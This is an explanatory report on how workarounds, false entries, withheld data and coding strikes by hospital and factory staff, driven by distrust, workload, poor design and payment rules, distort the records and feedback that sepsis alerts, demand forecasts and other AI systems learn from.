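# How workforce distrust corrupts the data and feedback that AI systems depend on

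## What AI systems take from workers' records, and how distrust changes it

Many AI systems that employers use depend on records their staff keep. A program that warns of dangerous infections uses the temperatures and breathing rates that nurses enter, and a program that forecasts demand for spare parts uses the withdrawals that storeroom clerks record. Developers train these systems on old records, and the systems then act on new ones, so a false entry can do harm at both stages. Employees make false entries for many reasons, including distrust, which here means a worker's expectation that a system, or those who control it, will be unreliable or will use the records against the worker's interests.

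Two kinds of software hold most of these records. Hospitals use electronic health record (EHR) software, in which clinicians record care, place orders and receive alerts. (The U.S. Code's *Title 42* uses "electronic health record" for the record itself, meaning health information on one person that authorised clinicians and staff create, manage and consult.) Companies use enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which joins their purchasing, stock, production, maintenance and accounting records. Employers bought both to run daily work and billing, mostly before anyone thought of training a model on the contents. AI built on this software uses whatever staff entered, including any shortcuts they took.

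*Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the American electronic health record vendor Epic trained on the records of 172 million patients. The model simulates a patient's future by predicting one recorded event after another, so strictly speaking it learns what staff tend to record next. In one test, a child counted as a new asthma case if an asthma code appeared at two outpatient visits or a single acute one. A death at home may be missing from the data unless someone reports it to the hospital. Nagarathnam and colleagues acknowledge that such outcomes vary in how well they match the actual clinical events.

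### One alert, from entry to retraining

Sepsis, the body's life-threatening response to an infection, is a convenient case to follow because hospitals already use AI to catch it on a large scale. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 731 hospitals were using the second version of Epic's sepsis model in August 2025, by Epic's count.

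Suppose a nurse counts a surgical patient's breaths, gets 26 a minute, and types 26 into the EHR. The number is now an input, meaning data that an AI system reads when it makes a prediction or takes an action. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the Epic model in the Mass General Brigham hospitals around Boston, and lists laboratory results, nurses' assessments, medicines and diagnoses among its other inputs. Every 15 minutes the model turns its inputs into a score between 0 and 100. A blank can also become an input. When nobody had recorded how a patient was getting oxygen, the software filled in "room air", in effect assuming that the patient needed no extra oxygen.

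If the score passes the hospital's chosen threshold, an alert appears on the nurse's screen. She can act on it or override it. An override is a user's decision to go against a system's alert or recommendation. Both responses are feedback, a term that covers any user response to a system's output, including ratings and corrections. The software also logs when she opened the alert and how quickly she closed it. Automatic records of how often and in what way people use a system are called usage data, and she may not know that they exist.

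An override does not necessarily mean that the model was wrong. Clinicians interviewed for *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* said they sometimes dismissed Epic's sepsis alert because it conflicted with their own assessment of the patient. They also dismissed it because the patient was already under evaluation for sepsis, because the alert interrupted something urgent, or because they were not on the patient's main care team. Only the first of these reasons implies that the model was wrong.

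Next a doctor orders a blood culture and antibiotics. This step gives rise to the label, the recorded answer that a model learns to predict or that testers compare it with. Wong and colleagues labelled an encounter as sepsis if the patient had a culture, at least two doses of antibiotics within a set window around it, and a worsening of two points or more on a scale of organ failure. Much of the label therefore depends on what clinicians decided to order. A septic patient whom nobody cultured or treated would be labelled as not having sepsis.

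The stay gets its diagnosis codes some days later. Some developers use a code as the label. *Ambulatory Risk Models for the Long-Term Prevention of Sepsis* counted a patient as septic whenever a sepsis code appeared on the patient's problem list. The Epic model includes diagnoses among its inputs, so a wrong code from this stay could affect the patient's scores in the next one. The choice of label matters a good deal even when everyone records honestly. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 encounters and got 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases. Differences between recorded labels and the truth, whether random or systematic, are called label noise.

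Finally, the hospital trains a model on the records it has stored. Mass General Brigham fitted its copy to about 250,000 encounters from the first five months of 2023. All four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied also tuned the second version on their own past records, and had run live alerts from the first version before they switched. Any of those records from the years of the older alerts include what staff did in response to them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this an outcome feedback loop, in which a decision affects an outcome that is then used in later training.

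*A global log for medical AI* (2025) measures part of this loop in a hospital risk model named BEACON. Staff ordered tests in 74% of the four-hour windows after one of its alarms, compared with 60% of randomly chosen periods. BEACON also treats a recent laboratory order as a partial sign that clinicians are worried, so its alarms change the data that its later scores depend on. Dutta and colleagues may have found a related effect in a sepsis model. When they kept only the scores from before the first order for a lactate test, which doctors use when they suspect sepsis, the model's ability to rank septic patients above others fell from 0.89 to 0.75, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Perhaps some of its apparent skill came from clinicians' own suspicions, already reflected in their orders, although the restriction probably changed the mix of patients too.

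A correct alert can look like a false alarm in the EHR. If the nurse acts early and the antibiotics prevent organ failure, the record shows an alert followed by no sepsis. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) makes the general point that when an AI system's recommendation changes what happens to the patient, the hospital may never observe the outcome it needs to check the prediction.

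Some AI systems use the way workers keep records as an input. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) tested a model that infers how worried nurses are from patterns in their documentation, since nurses check on a patient more often and write more when something seems wrong. The trial randomly assigned 74 hospital units to see the model's scores or not. Across 60,893 hospital stays, patients whose teams saw the scores had a 35.6% lower risk of death and a 24.9% higher risk of an unplanned transfer to intensive care. Rossetti said in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* that the system "would not work without the decisions and expert opinions of nurses' data inputs". If nurses suspected that managers were studying their charting and charted more or less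 often as a result, they would distort the scores even if every value they recorded was accurate.

### The same path in a company's records

In business software, the labels are often fields that an office worker once filled in to get an order shipped. In *SALT*, Klein, Biehl and colleagues (2025) released a dataset of 500,908 sales orders from one company's ERP system, dated 2018 to 2020, for training models that complete orders automatically. The models use twenty-one fields to predict eight others, including the payment terms and the shipping point. Klein and colleagues, who work at the software company SAP, warn of considerable noise in the inputs because people type much of the data by hand. Different employees handle the same situation differently, make mistakes and leave fields blank. Nothing in the paper's account suggests distrust; such noise is normal in manual records, and any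 effect of distrust adds to it.

*Evaluating SAP RPT-1 for Enterprise Business Process Prediction* (Lal, 2026) reports that SAP's main ERP product ships with about 24 machine-learning functions, including predictions of late deliveries, late payments and machine failures. Most of them need conventional training. Lal tested a newer kind of model, SAP's RPT-1, which needs none. The user gives it past records with the answers filled in, plus the new records, and it predicts the missing answers right away. On made-up data that imitated SAP tables, its score for spotting faulty records rose from 0.856 with 100 example rows to 0.912 with 2,048, on the same scale from guessing to perfect. SAP describes its successor, RPT-1.5, as working from example records in the same way. A false entry can affect these models' predictions without retraining, so a wrong supplier rating saved in the morning can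 be one of the examples behind a prediction that afternoon.

### Workarounds, miscoding, withholding and refusal

Workers who do not want to feed a system as its designers intended can do several quite different things.

A workaround is a way of doing work that departs from the procedure a system prescribes. For example, a nurse who is supposed to chart at each bedside might instead take notes on paper and type them all in at the end of the shift. The recorded times would then be wrong, even if all the values were right.

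Miscoding is knowingly recording a wrong category or value. For example, a mechanic who knows that a pump failed because nobody greased it might pick "normal wear" from the menu.

Withholding is leaving out information or expertise one could have supplied. For example, a sales planner hears that a big customer will close a plant in spring but leaves the comment field on the forecast empty.

Open refusal means declining to take part and saying so. For example, call-centre agents might tell their supervisor that they will no longer rate the replies an AI assistant suggests.

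Refusal is the easiest of these behaviours for data users to deal with, because it leaves a gap and a reason for the gap. The planner's empty field looks the same as one left by a planner who had nothing to add. The mechanic's entry is worse, because it is false but complete and correctly formatted. Software can blur these distinctions. As the oxygen example shows, when a program replaces blanks with a standard value, even an open refusal to record becomes a definite statement about the patient. One behaviour can also turn into another. The nurse with the folded sheet is only working around the system until she makes up a reading she forgot to take.

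### Two kinds of distrust, and what else could explain a false entry

Workers can distrust a tool because it seems to make mistakes. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care* (2025), a review of health professionals' views, found that some attributed their poor acceptance of sepsis alerts to frequent false alarms, low precision and opaque algorithms. This distrust can be reasonable. Wong and colleagues found that when a sepsis alert was set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the encounters it flagged were sepsis, depending on the hospital.

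A more accurate tool does not cure distrust of the employer's intentions, and may well make it worse. Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise capture in workplace AI*, describe how a worker's correction to an AI assistant can become a log entry, then part of a training set, then part of a successor assistant that the employer keeps when the worker leaves. They argue that workers who expect such reuse to hurt them begin to withhold what they know. Their conceptual article draws on earlier research into knowledge hiding and does not measure how often this happens. Efforts to protect the data can provoke the same suspicion. *Ontology-Aware Design Patterns for Clinical AI Systems* (2026) proposes tagging every clinical record that an AI system has influenced, so that hospitals can see when a model is about to be trained on its own output, but acknowledges that clinicians may see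 the tags as surveillance of their judgement.

Several causes are unrelated to either kind of distrust: overwork, poor design, rules on payment and reporting, and plain error. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* (2024) describes poor design in a children's intensive care unit. The sepsis alert continued unless the nurse completed a follow-up form exactly as the software required, and routine breathing treatments set off about 15% of alerts. Reporting rules give US hospitals a stake in what nurses write down, whether or not the hospitals have any AI. Quality reporting for these hospitals is based on one of the three sepsis definitions that Dutta and colleagues compared, and that definition counts signs such as rapid breathing.

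If the EHR shows 16 breaths a minute for the surgical patient, who is breathing 26 times a minute, any of these causes could have produced that entry. The right-hand column gives the pattern one would expect across many such entries if that row's cause were the main one.

| Cause | How 16 got into the record | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust of the tool's accuracy | The nurse expects another false alarm and enters a number that will not set one off | Normal-looking values multiply after a run of false alarms and thin out once the tool improves |
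| Distrust of the employer's intentions | She believes that managers time her responses to alerts, and avoids starting the clock | The change begins when managers gain access to the figures, and better accuracy makes no difference |
| Workload | She has too many patients to count breaths and types a usual value | Usual values rise with the number of patients per nurse, on wards without the alert as well |
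| Poor design | The form offers 16 as its default and she clicks through | The pattern starts and stops with a version of the form |
| Payment or reporting rules | A rate above 20 would help to bring the patient under the quality measure | Values bunch at 20 or just below, and move when the rule does |
| Plain error | She counted 26 and hit the wrong key | Mistakes scatter in both directions, and she corrects this one when a colleague points it out |

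Someone first has to establish that the entry is false, which takes an independent reading, such as one from a bedside monitor. The causes also reinforce one another. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed 48 studies that covered alerts from wearable monitors, and in 30 of them the effects were mainly negative. False alarms made extra work, tired staff began to ignore alarms, and staff in some hospitals deliberately switched them off. Their behaviour could be attributed to workload or to distrust of the tool, and a log of silenced alarms would look the same in both cases.

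Logs therefore need to be read alongside other evidence. Koppel, Wetterneck and Telles (2008), in *Workarounds to barcode medication administration systems*, observed staff at work, interviewed them and examined the override logs, and identified 31 causes for 15 workarounds. Interviews are less reliable where distrust of the employer is the suspected cause, because a nurse who fears what managers will do with her charting has the same reason to be careful with an interviewer they sent. In that case, comparing the data from before and after managers gained access to it probably gives better evidence than anything she says.

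### When departing from procedure is the right thing to do

Workers sometimes depart from procedure for honest reasons. Suppose a patient goes into severe allergic shock. The EHR requires an order on the screen before the drug is given, but the nurse gives adrenaline at once on a doctor's shouted instruction and enters the order afterwards. Or suppose a night-shift mechanic takes a bearing from an unstaffed storeroom, gets the production line moving again, and books the part out in the morning. Both have worked around the system, and most of their colleagues would think less of them if they had not. The clinicians who closed a sepsis alert because a patient needed them immediately did something similar.

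An entry is dishonest if the person making it knows it is false and intends others to rely on it. The damage an entry does to an AI system depends on how far it differs from what happened, so an honest entry can also do damage. If a nurse records a dose of adrenaline twenty minutes after giving it and the EHR stamps it with the time of entry, a model trained on the record will learn that the patient got the drug twenty minutes later than they did. A note of the true time would prevent this, provided that the software has a field for it and the nurse does not expect anyone to hold the delay in recording against her.

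## Workarounds and false entries in hospital record systems

Barcode checks on medicines are a good place to study false entries because the software specifies every step and researchers have followed nurses on wards to see which steps they take. The checks are meant to confirm that the right patient gets the right drug and dose, by the right route and at the right time.

### How a barcode check should work, and fifteen ways around it

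In the systems Koppel and colleagues studied, a nurse scans her own badge to log in, collects the medicines, and compares their labels with the patient's medication list on a screen. She scans the barcode on each packet and then the one on the patient's wristband. If the drug does not match the order or the patient, the software warns her. She can correct the mistake, or override the warning and give a reason. Then she gives the medicine and documents it. A central database stores every warning, override and dose.

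Someone who later trains a model on that database will probably assume that a wristband scan and a documented dose mean a nurse was at the bedside with the drug and the patient took it around the recorded time. That assumption holds only if nurses follow the steps in order.

Koppel and colleagues studied five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They made 62 structured observations, shadowed 31 nurses, interviewed nurses, pharmacists and managers, and sat in on staff meetings. At one hospital they joined a team that listed 202 ways giving medicines could go wrong, 92 of them involving the barcode system. They also read a month of override logs from four of the hospitals. They combined these methods because medication errors are a sensitive subject and staff often hide their workarounds.

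Researchers identified 15 types of workaround to the barcode systems hospitals use when giving drugs. Seven involve skipping a step, such as giving a drug without scanning it or relying on the scanner's alarm instead of reading the label. In one, the nurse documents a dose before the patient has taken it. The other seven change or add a step. Nurses stuck spare copies of wristband barcodes on doorjambs, clipboards and supply cupboards, and some wore several patients' codes on one arm. They took tablets out of their packets and kept the barcodes on a sleeve to scan them all at once. They muted alarms that might disturb patients.

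The logs show that nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of the medicines they charted and 4.2% of the patients. Koppel and colleagues warn against treating these figures as the frequency of workarounds. Some overrides may be unavoidable, such as when a barcode is torn, and some workarounds don't require an override. If a nurse scans a copy of the barcode on the doorjamb, for example, the log records her as fully compliant. The override rate therefore omits some of the bypasses that do the most damage to the data.

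### What a bypass leaves in the record

All the workarounds in this table come from Koppel and colleagues' list.

| What the nurse does | What the record shows | What may have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Scans a copy of the wristband at the nursing station | She identified the patient | Nobody checked who was in the bed |
| Scans one packet four times for a four-tablet dose | Four correct tablets | One of the other packets held a different strength, or a different drug |
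| Documents the dose and then prepares it | The patient took it at that time | The patient took it later, or refused it |
| Gives 4 mg of morphine from a 10 mg syringe and leaves the automatic entry alone | 10 mg given | 4 mg given |
| Gives the drug without scanning it and overrides the check | A dose with no scan, and a reason | Probably much what the record shows, though the reason may be wrong |

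The override is the only one of these that an analyst could easily filter out. The morphine entry shows no sign of error, so a model trained on many entries like it would learn to expect from 10 mg the pain relief that 4 mg provides.

Some workarounds make care look worse than it was. Relias Media's *Staff Workarounds Pose Medication Error Risk* describes a health system whose data contained many scans of the wrong patient, each with an error report. Nurses were deliberately leaving the previous patient's details in the scanner because clearing them took too many mouse clicks. A model of medication errors trained with those reports as labels would have learned partly to detect this shortcut.

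Hospitals without barcodes have similar problems. Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2025), in *I know I shouldn't but …*, describe how nurses used electronic medication charts on six wards of two Australian hospitals. The study had 113 participants, and a researcher observed all or part of 91 shifts. The fieldwork seems to be much older than the article, since its ethics approvals date from about 2010. Some nurses gave a medicine early and signed for it at the scheduled time, so the record showed a dose given on time. Certain drugs required a second nurse to witness the dose at the bedside, but sometimes both nurses signed while preparing the drug and only one went. When a dose was more than an hour late, nurses could mark it "delayed" to remove the overdue alert from the screen. The staff who supported the software knew that its times were unreliable, and one said that from the system's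 side you had to "make some inferences" about what nurses had really been doing.

### Most of the causes are faults of design and staffing

Koppel and colleagues traced the 15 workarounds to 31 probable causes. They classed 11 as technological, 12 as organisational, and the rest as related to the task (three), the building or surroundings (three) or the patient (two). The causes included dead batteries, computer carts that did not fit through patients' doors, and wristbands that patients had chewed. On some packets, a sticker reminding the nurse to scan the barcode covered it. In other cases, the pharmacy sent 10 mg tablets for a 20 mg order.

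Judging by their descriptions, 22 of the 31 causes are faults in equipment, supplies, procedures, training or staffing, and five more come from patients or the surroundings. The other four concern what staff think. Some nurses found the system slow and cumbersome, some saw parts of the job as the pharmacy's, and some did not see why scanning mattered. The fourth is the opposite of distrust, because some nurses trusted the scanner so much that they stopped reading the labels. Fear of the employer is not on the list, and Koppel and colleagues found none of the workarounds malicious. However, they were not looking specifically for distrust, and a nurse who feared her managers would have been unlikely to enter that as her reason for an override.

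One cause usually contributes to several workarounds. A slow scanning procedure played a part in 14 of the 15, and 19 different causes could lead a nurse to give a drug without scanning it.

In *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, a Dutch team (van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues, 2020) measured which conditions go with workarounds, using observations from four hospitals between 2014 and 2016. The nurses knew they were being watched but not exactly what the observers were recording. The observers saw at least one workaround in 62.7% of 5,793 medication administrations. The odds of a workaround were 5.6 times as high when a ward had six or more patients per nurse as when it had five or fewer, and 3.6 times as high in the late evening round as in the morning. A nurse's experience made no significant difference.

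That is the pattern one would expect if workload were the main cause, but it is not conclusive, because wards with more patients per nurse may differ in other ways and the study did not measure trust. *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2018), an earlier analysis of the same observations, found that the odds of a medication error were about three times as high when a nurse used a workaround. Its abstract reports workarounds in 66% of administrations, without explaining the difference from the later figure. Most of the errors were missed doses, and a shortage of nurses could cause both these and the workarounds.

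A Norwegian study found a similar pattern. Mulac and colleagues (2021) watched 44 nurses give 884 medicines to 213 patients in a 700-bed hospital and saw departures from policy in more than half of their observations, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021). For 66% of the patients, nurses departed from policy while dispensing the medicines, before reaching the bedside.

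The equipment problems have changed little since Koppel and colleagues' fieldwork. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, describes broken wristband printers, laptops borrowed by other staff, and liquid medicines that made their own labels illegible. In *Facilitators and barriers in using barcode technology to ensure safe medication dispensing*, pharmacists at a children's hospital complained of too many clicks and pop-up windows. The patient safety organisation ECRI listed barcode workarounds among its ten main concerns for 2024, according to Outpatient Surgery's *Ideas That Work* (2024).

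The scanners can still be useful. *An Evaluation of the Impact of Barcode Patient and Medication Scanning* (Barakat and Franklin, 2020) compared two similar surgical wards in a British hospital. Drug rounds took about as long with barcodes as without, and nurses confirmed patients' identities more often on the barcode ward than on the other ward, where they did so 74% of the time. In four of the hospitals that Koppel and colleagues studied, nurses apparently changed what they were about to do in response to 23,828 warnings in one year.

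Bad equipment also cannot fully explain why some wards scan medication barcodes less than others. *Understanding the facilitators and barriers to barcode medication administration by nursing staff* (Grailey, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) compared similar wards of a London hospital with high and low scanning rates. According to a summary by AHRQ PSNet, an American patient safety website, nurses on both kinds of ward described the same barriers, which suggests that team culture and accountability matter a great deal.

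### Fear of blame

The best evidence of distrust in these studies comes from an alert for overdue medicines, which Debono and colleagues observed in both of their hospitals. At one hospital, the alert appeared beside the patient's name on the ward list, and a staffing book or, on some wards, a whiteboard showed which nurse had that patient, so everyone could see who was late. Nurses there took the alert as a sign of personal failure and worried that others would think them lazy or unable to cope, although formal reprimands were rare.

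At the other hospital, the flag appeared only when someone opened the patient's chart, and a team of nurses shared the patients. Most nurses there saw it as a useful reminder. The hospitals differed in other ways, and Debono and colleagues did not count how often nurses in each one marked doses "delayed" or signed for them at a false time. Still, a nurse at the first hospital would understandably be more tempted to clear the flag, because showing it to her whole ward made it feel like a measure of performance.

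Nurses also distrusted their managers, who they said tacitly expected them to break policy when the ward was short of staff but would not back them if a patient came to harm. One casual nurse expected to be "hung out to dry". Nurses who expect this have a reason to make the record look compliant, whatever they think of the software. The expectation also makes them careful about what they tell researchers. One nurse denied in a private interview ever using workarounds, although the researcher had seen that nurse use them.

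Some nurses falsely signed as witnesses without going to the bedside because they trusted the colleague who was giving the drug, and one nurse took this as a mark of professional respect. The false entries came from this trust and from a rule that the nurses did not have the staff to follow. A nurse on another shift said that if two of them went to the bedside for every intravenous drug, patients would die waiting for the rest of their medicines.

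### Examinations that nobody saw

False entries in doctors' notes seem to have more to do with money. Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*, compared notes with the care observed in two American emergency departments. Observers followed nine trainee doctors through 180 consultations, recording the audio and ticking off each part of the physical examination. The doctors thought the study was about how they worked and how long it took. Three other participants withdrew their data on privacy grounds after learning the study's real purpose, so the published figures may slightly understate how often the group's notes were false.

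For the review of systems in an emergency note, the doctor asks about symptoms in up to 14 body systems. The median note covered all 14, but the recordings confirmed a median of five. The recordings confirmed 38.5% of all the systems listed in the notes. For the physical examination, observers confirmed 53.2% of the entries they could check. Some of the unconfirmed examination entries may be accurate, because the observers, most of them undergraduates, could have missed a quick manoeuvre or an examination that took place while they were not with the doctor.

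Ready-made text accounts for much of the gap. In 97 of 177 notes, the doctor used a stock statement that all other systems were negative. The recordings confirmed 707 of the 1,304 entries made outside that statement. The statement covered another 657 systems, and the recordings supported only 48 of those, or about 7%. Berdahl and colleagues could not separate the effects of templates, checkboxes and copied text, so their figures measure the result of such shortcuts and not the amount of copying.

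The doctors mostly examined the parts of the body relevant to a patient's complaint and made false entries for the rest. Among patients with abdominal, urinary or genital complaints, the observers could not confirm 3 of 55 recorded abdominal or genital examinations, compared with 27 of 33 for the ears, nose and throat. Among patients with chest pain or shortness of breath, they could not confirm 4 of 38 heart and lung examinations, compared with 22 of 26 for the ears, nose and throat.

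Payment rules explain this better than distrust does. Since 1995 the agency that runs Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, had tied payment to what doctors document, so a longer list of body systems could support a larger bill. A doctor who distrusted the record system, or feared how the hospital would use the notes, would have little reason to add examinations of healthy ears. Berdahl and colleagues recommend that payers stop rewarding longer notes.

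The study did not test whether payment was the cause, and it collected no billing codes. Each doctor behaved much the same at both hospitals, so local billing pressure seems to have made little difference. Habits learned in training or templates that fill themselves in would produce the same pattern. The agency planned to relax its documentation requirements for office visits from 2021, which allows a better test. If payment was the main cause, unsupported entries should have become rarer in office notes after that date but persisted wherever the old rules still applied.

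A required field can fill with false answers even when nobody gains from them. New York State asked hospitals to record whether admitted patients had jobs and how they travelled to work, and one large hospital group made the employment field compulsory in its emergency departments. Guilherme, Iyeke and colleagues (2023), in *Meaningless Use*, checked 100 admissions at one of its hospitals. The clinicians had entered "N/A" for 92 patients and "retired" for the other eight. Registration clerks, who ask every patient about work because the hospital needs the answer to get paid, had recorded at least 17 of the same patients as employed or self-employed. (The article gives a higher number in its discussion and does not reconcile the two.)

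Guilherme and colleagues then asked 45 doctors and physician assistants about the field. Nearly all of those who skipped it called the question irrelevant to the visit. One feared that someone would use the answers to discriminate against patients. That motive is very close to distrust, although the clinician feared for patients and not for themselves, and it was one answer among dozens. Accuracy also had no clear link to how busy the department usually was at that hour. A policymaker who read "N/A" as "unemployed" would conclude that none of the hospital's emergency patients had a job.

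### Loud and quiet resistance to new systems

Staff in all of these studies kept using the system, at least on the surface, but doctors at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles rebelled. The hospital had required them to enter orders for drugs and tests in software instead of on paper, which was supposed to reduce errors and warn of dangerous drug combinations. It suspended the software in January 2003 after doctors complained that it was endangering patients and took too much work, according to a newspaper report recounted in Digital Health's *Cedars-Sinai Suspends Use of New Clinical IT System* (2003). The Hospitalist's *Blessing or Curse?* dates the shutdown to three months after the launch and attributes it to a "full-blown staff rebellion".

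The complaints combined distrust of the tool with objections to the workload, and both seem to have had some basis. eWeek's *CPOE Failure Offers Lessons* (2004) reports that the hospital's own review found problems in the clinical and administrative workflows. The hospital waited before making a second attempt, according to the California Healthline headline *Cedars-Sinai Will Not Restart Computer Physician Order Entry System Before 2006*. None of these accounts mentions false orders. The doctors had no need to enter any because they got the system switched off. An analyst would find a few months of orders in the data, followed by a gap with a known date and a public explanation.

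Nurses on a group of London wards resisted much less openly. *Barcode medication administration system use and safety implications* covers 613,868 doses on five wards in the first 16 months after a hospital trust introduced Epic's record system in 2019. On two urology wards, nurses at first scanned more than half of medicines and patients, but both rates had halved by July 2020. On the acute medical ward, the busiest of the five, scanning fell from about 25% to about 5%. When nurses recorded why they had not scanned, they increasingly chose the first reason on the menu.

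During observations elsewhere in the hospital trust, some staff showed distrust of the system, saying that it did not work and should be avoided. The researchers also heard that staff lacked the confidence to complain about poor equipment, which suggests that some thought speaking up would do little good. The researchers considered workload at least as important, and the pandemic began before the study ended. Scanning rose on only one ward, from under 20% of medicines to over 55%. Senior nurses there had begun a campaign and discussed the problems openly with their team.

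Nurses on the other wards kept giving medicines and documenting them in the software, but they scanned fewer and fewer of the doses. The doses they did scan were not a representative sample, because they scanned more often during regular drug rounds, and scanned tablets and capsules more often than inhalers or ointments. An analyst who kept only the scanned doses, hoping for cleaner data, would end up with a dataset weighted towards tablets that nurses gave at routine times on calmer wards.

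### The French coding strike

French hospital doctors have withheld data openly and together. The state pays hospitals according to their activity, which it calculates from the data they report. *Impact du contrôle T2A sur le codage des établissements du Nord-Pas-de-Calais* explains that the national health insurer audits the coding of this data every year. A hospital that stops coding can still treat patients, but it cannot bill properly for them.

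In October 2019 about a thousand doctors and other staff met in Paris for the first general assembly of a collective formed to defend public hospitals. According to the medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin, they argued at length over whether to stop coding. Some called stopping a political gesture and others thought it counterproductive. They voted to stop, and three weeks later 17 hospital sites had done so, 14 of them in the Paris region.

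By early 2020, the coding strike continued at only one group of public hospitals, AP-HP in Paris. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *AP-HP, la grève du codage a entraîné une perte* (2020) put the group's loss at €6 million, which could rise to €160 million if the hospitals did not catch up on all the missing codes. The doctor who chaired the supervisory board's discussion of these figures said he understood why the strike had lasted, because a reform of activity-based payment would take years to have any effect.

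The doctors withheld codes to put pressure on the government, because codes bring in money. Distrust of what the hospitals would do with the records does not seem to have started the strike, and the doctors had no quarrel with the software. They withheld the codes openly, so an analyst could find out which sites had stopped and roughly when, and could leave those months out. If nobody told the analyst, the damage could be serious, because a model that takes its labels from diagnosis codes, as some sepsis models do, would treat every uncoded patient as healthy.

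Management's response may have created distrust that was absent at the start. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, a head of department at Bicêtre hospital told an assembly of the collective that his group of departments would receive €150,000 only if it caught up on its coding and ended the strike, a condition he called punitive. The newspaper also reported that the collective accused AP-HP of threatening coding technicians with financial and disciplinary penalties. A team that has to code months of old cases to release its own funding has a strong incentive to finish quickly. The codes it enters may well be less accurate than those from before the strike, but they would look like ordinary data, unlike the gap the strike left.

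## False entries and parallel records in business planning systems

ERP software joins the records of a company's departments, so one false entry can alter several departments' records within minutes, whereas a false entry in a patient's chart mostly affects data about that patient. Kallinikos argues in *Deconstructing Information Packages* that ERP packages treat an organisation as an extended series of transactions within and across departments. Many of these transactions begin when someone types in a number.

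### How one delivery reaches four departments

Suppose a factory orders 40 bearings. When they arrive, a storeroom clerk books a goods receipt, an entry that confirms what came. The software adds 40 bearings to stock and closes the purchase order, so the buyer stops chasing the supplier. Production planners can now schedule a job that was waiting for bearings. In the accounts, the value of the stock and the company's debt to the supplier both rise. When the invoice comes, the software compares it with the order and the receipt, and the company pays if all three agree.

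Now suppose that only 30 bearings came but the clerk accepted the 40 already on the screen. The buyer does not ask for the other ten, the planners schedule a job that will run out of bearings, and the company pays for 40. An analyst who checked the stock records against purchasing and accounts would find that they agree, because all three contain the clerk's mistake. A model trained on these records to predict which suppliers will deliver short would treat this order as a full delivery.

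People who make such entries may know little about where the data goes next. Drum, Pernsteiner and Revak (2017), in *Workarounds in an SAP environment*, interviewed staff at a multinational that was partway through introducing SAP's software. Workarounds there made the accounting information less complete, less neutral and less accurate, and users often did not understand how their work fit into the chain of tasks. However, the interviewees were systems designers and advisers, who could more easily notice that users misunderstood the software than that they feared it. Companies can add checks to limit the damage, but Pernsteiner, Drum and Revak (2018) point out in *Control or chaos* that those checks may cancel some of the efficiency gains the company bought the software to achieve.

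### Forty on the shelf, ten in the software

False entries can also be deliberate. Suppose a shelf holds 40 pump seals, and each month the software orders enough to bring the stock up to 50. It should order 10. But the planner responsible for the seals thinks automatic ordering will leave her short, so she changes the recorded stock to 10, and the software orders 40.

The table covers the next six months. For simplicity, suppose the factory uses 10 seals a month, deliveries arrive immediately, and someone counts the seals on the shelf and corrects the figure at the end of the third month.

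| End of month | Seals on the shelf | Seals in the software | Software buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false entry) | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| 1 | 70 | 40 | 10 |
| 2 | 70 | 40 | 10 |
| 3 (after the count) | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| 4 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 6 | 40 | 40 | 10 |

With honest entries, the software would have bought 10 seals each time, or 70 in all. It still buys 70, so the total looks normal, but it places one very large order and later goes three months without ordering any. A demand model trained on purchase orders, such as one the supplier uses to plan its own production, would learn that the factory's needs rise and fall sharply, even though they never changed.

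A model trained on storeroom withdrawals might do better, depending on how the planner removed 30 seals from the stock records. If she entered them as a counting correction, the withdrawal records are still accurate, although the accounts show a loss that never happened. If she booked them out to a repair job, the software shows 40 seals used that month instead of 10, and average monthly use over the year rises from 10 to 12.5.

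The effect on safety stock, the reserve a company keeps against unexpected demand, is larger. Planning programs often set this reserve in proportion to the standard deviation of past use. Steady use of 10 seals a month has a standard deviation of zero, but one month of 40 among eleven of 10 raises it to 8.7. A common formula multiplies this by 1.64, for a 95% chance of not running out during a one-month wait for delivery, which would give a reserve of 14 seals. If the person who counted the shelf entered the 30 extra seals as a counting correction, the false withdrawal would stay in the usage history and the company would continue to hold the reserve.

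That person would also have found 70 seals where the software showed 40, and might reasonably conclude that the software's stock figures are unreliable and start keeping a private list. One planner's distrust can therefore give her colleagues what looks like a good reason to distrust the software too.

### Wrong records at a train maintenance company

Wrong stock figures can also have more mundane causes. Ignatiadis (2007), in *ERP use, control and drift*, studied five companies, mainly the British train maintenance business of Alstom, which used SAP. When Alstom's staff counted a shelf and found a discrepancy, they needed the finance department's authorisation to correct the figure, because the stock had a value in the accounts. Sometimes finance did not give it, either because the storeroom staff lacked the paperwork or because finance neglected the request. After two counting periods,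 SAP no longer accepted the correction, so the false figure remained even though staff knew the right one and had tried to enter it. As a result, staff could use some parts without any record, and could not find others that SAP listed as in stock.

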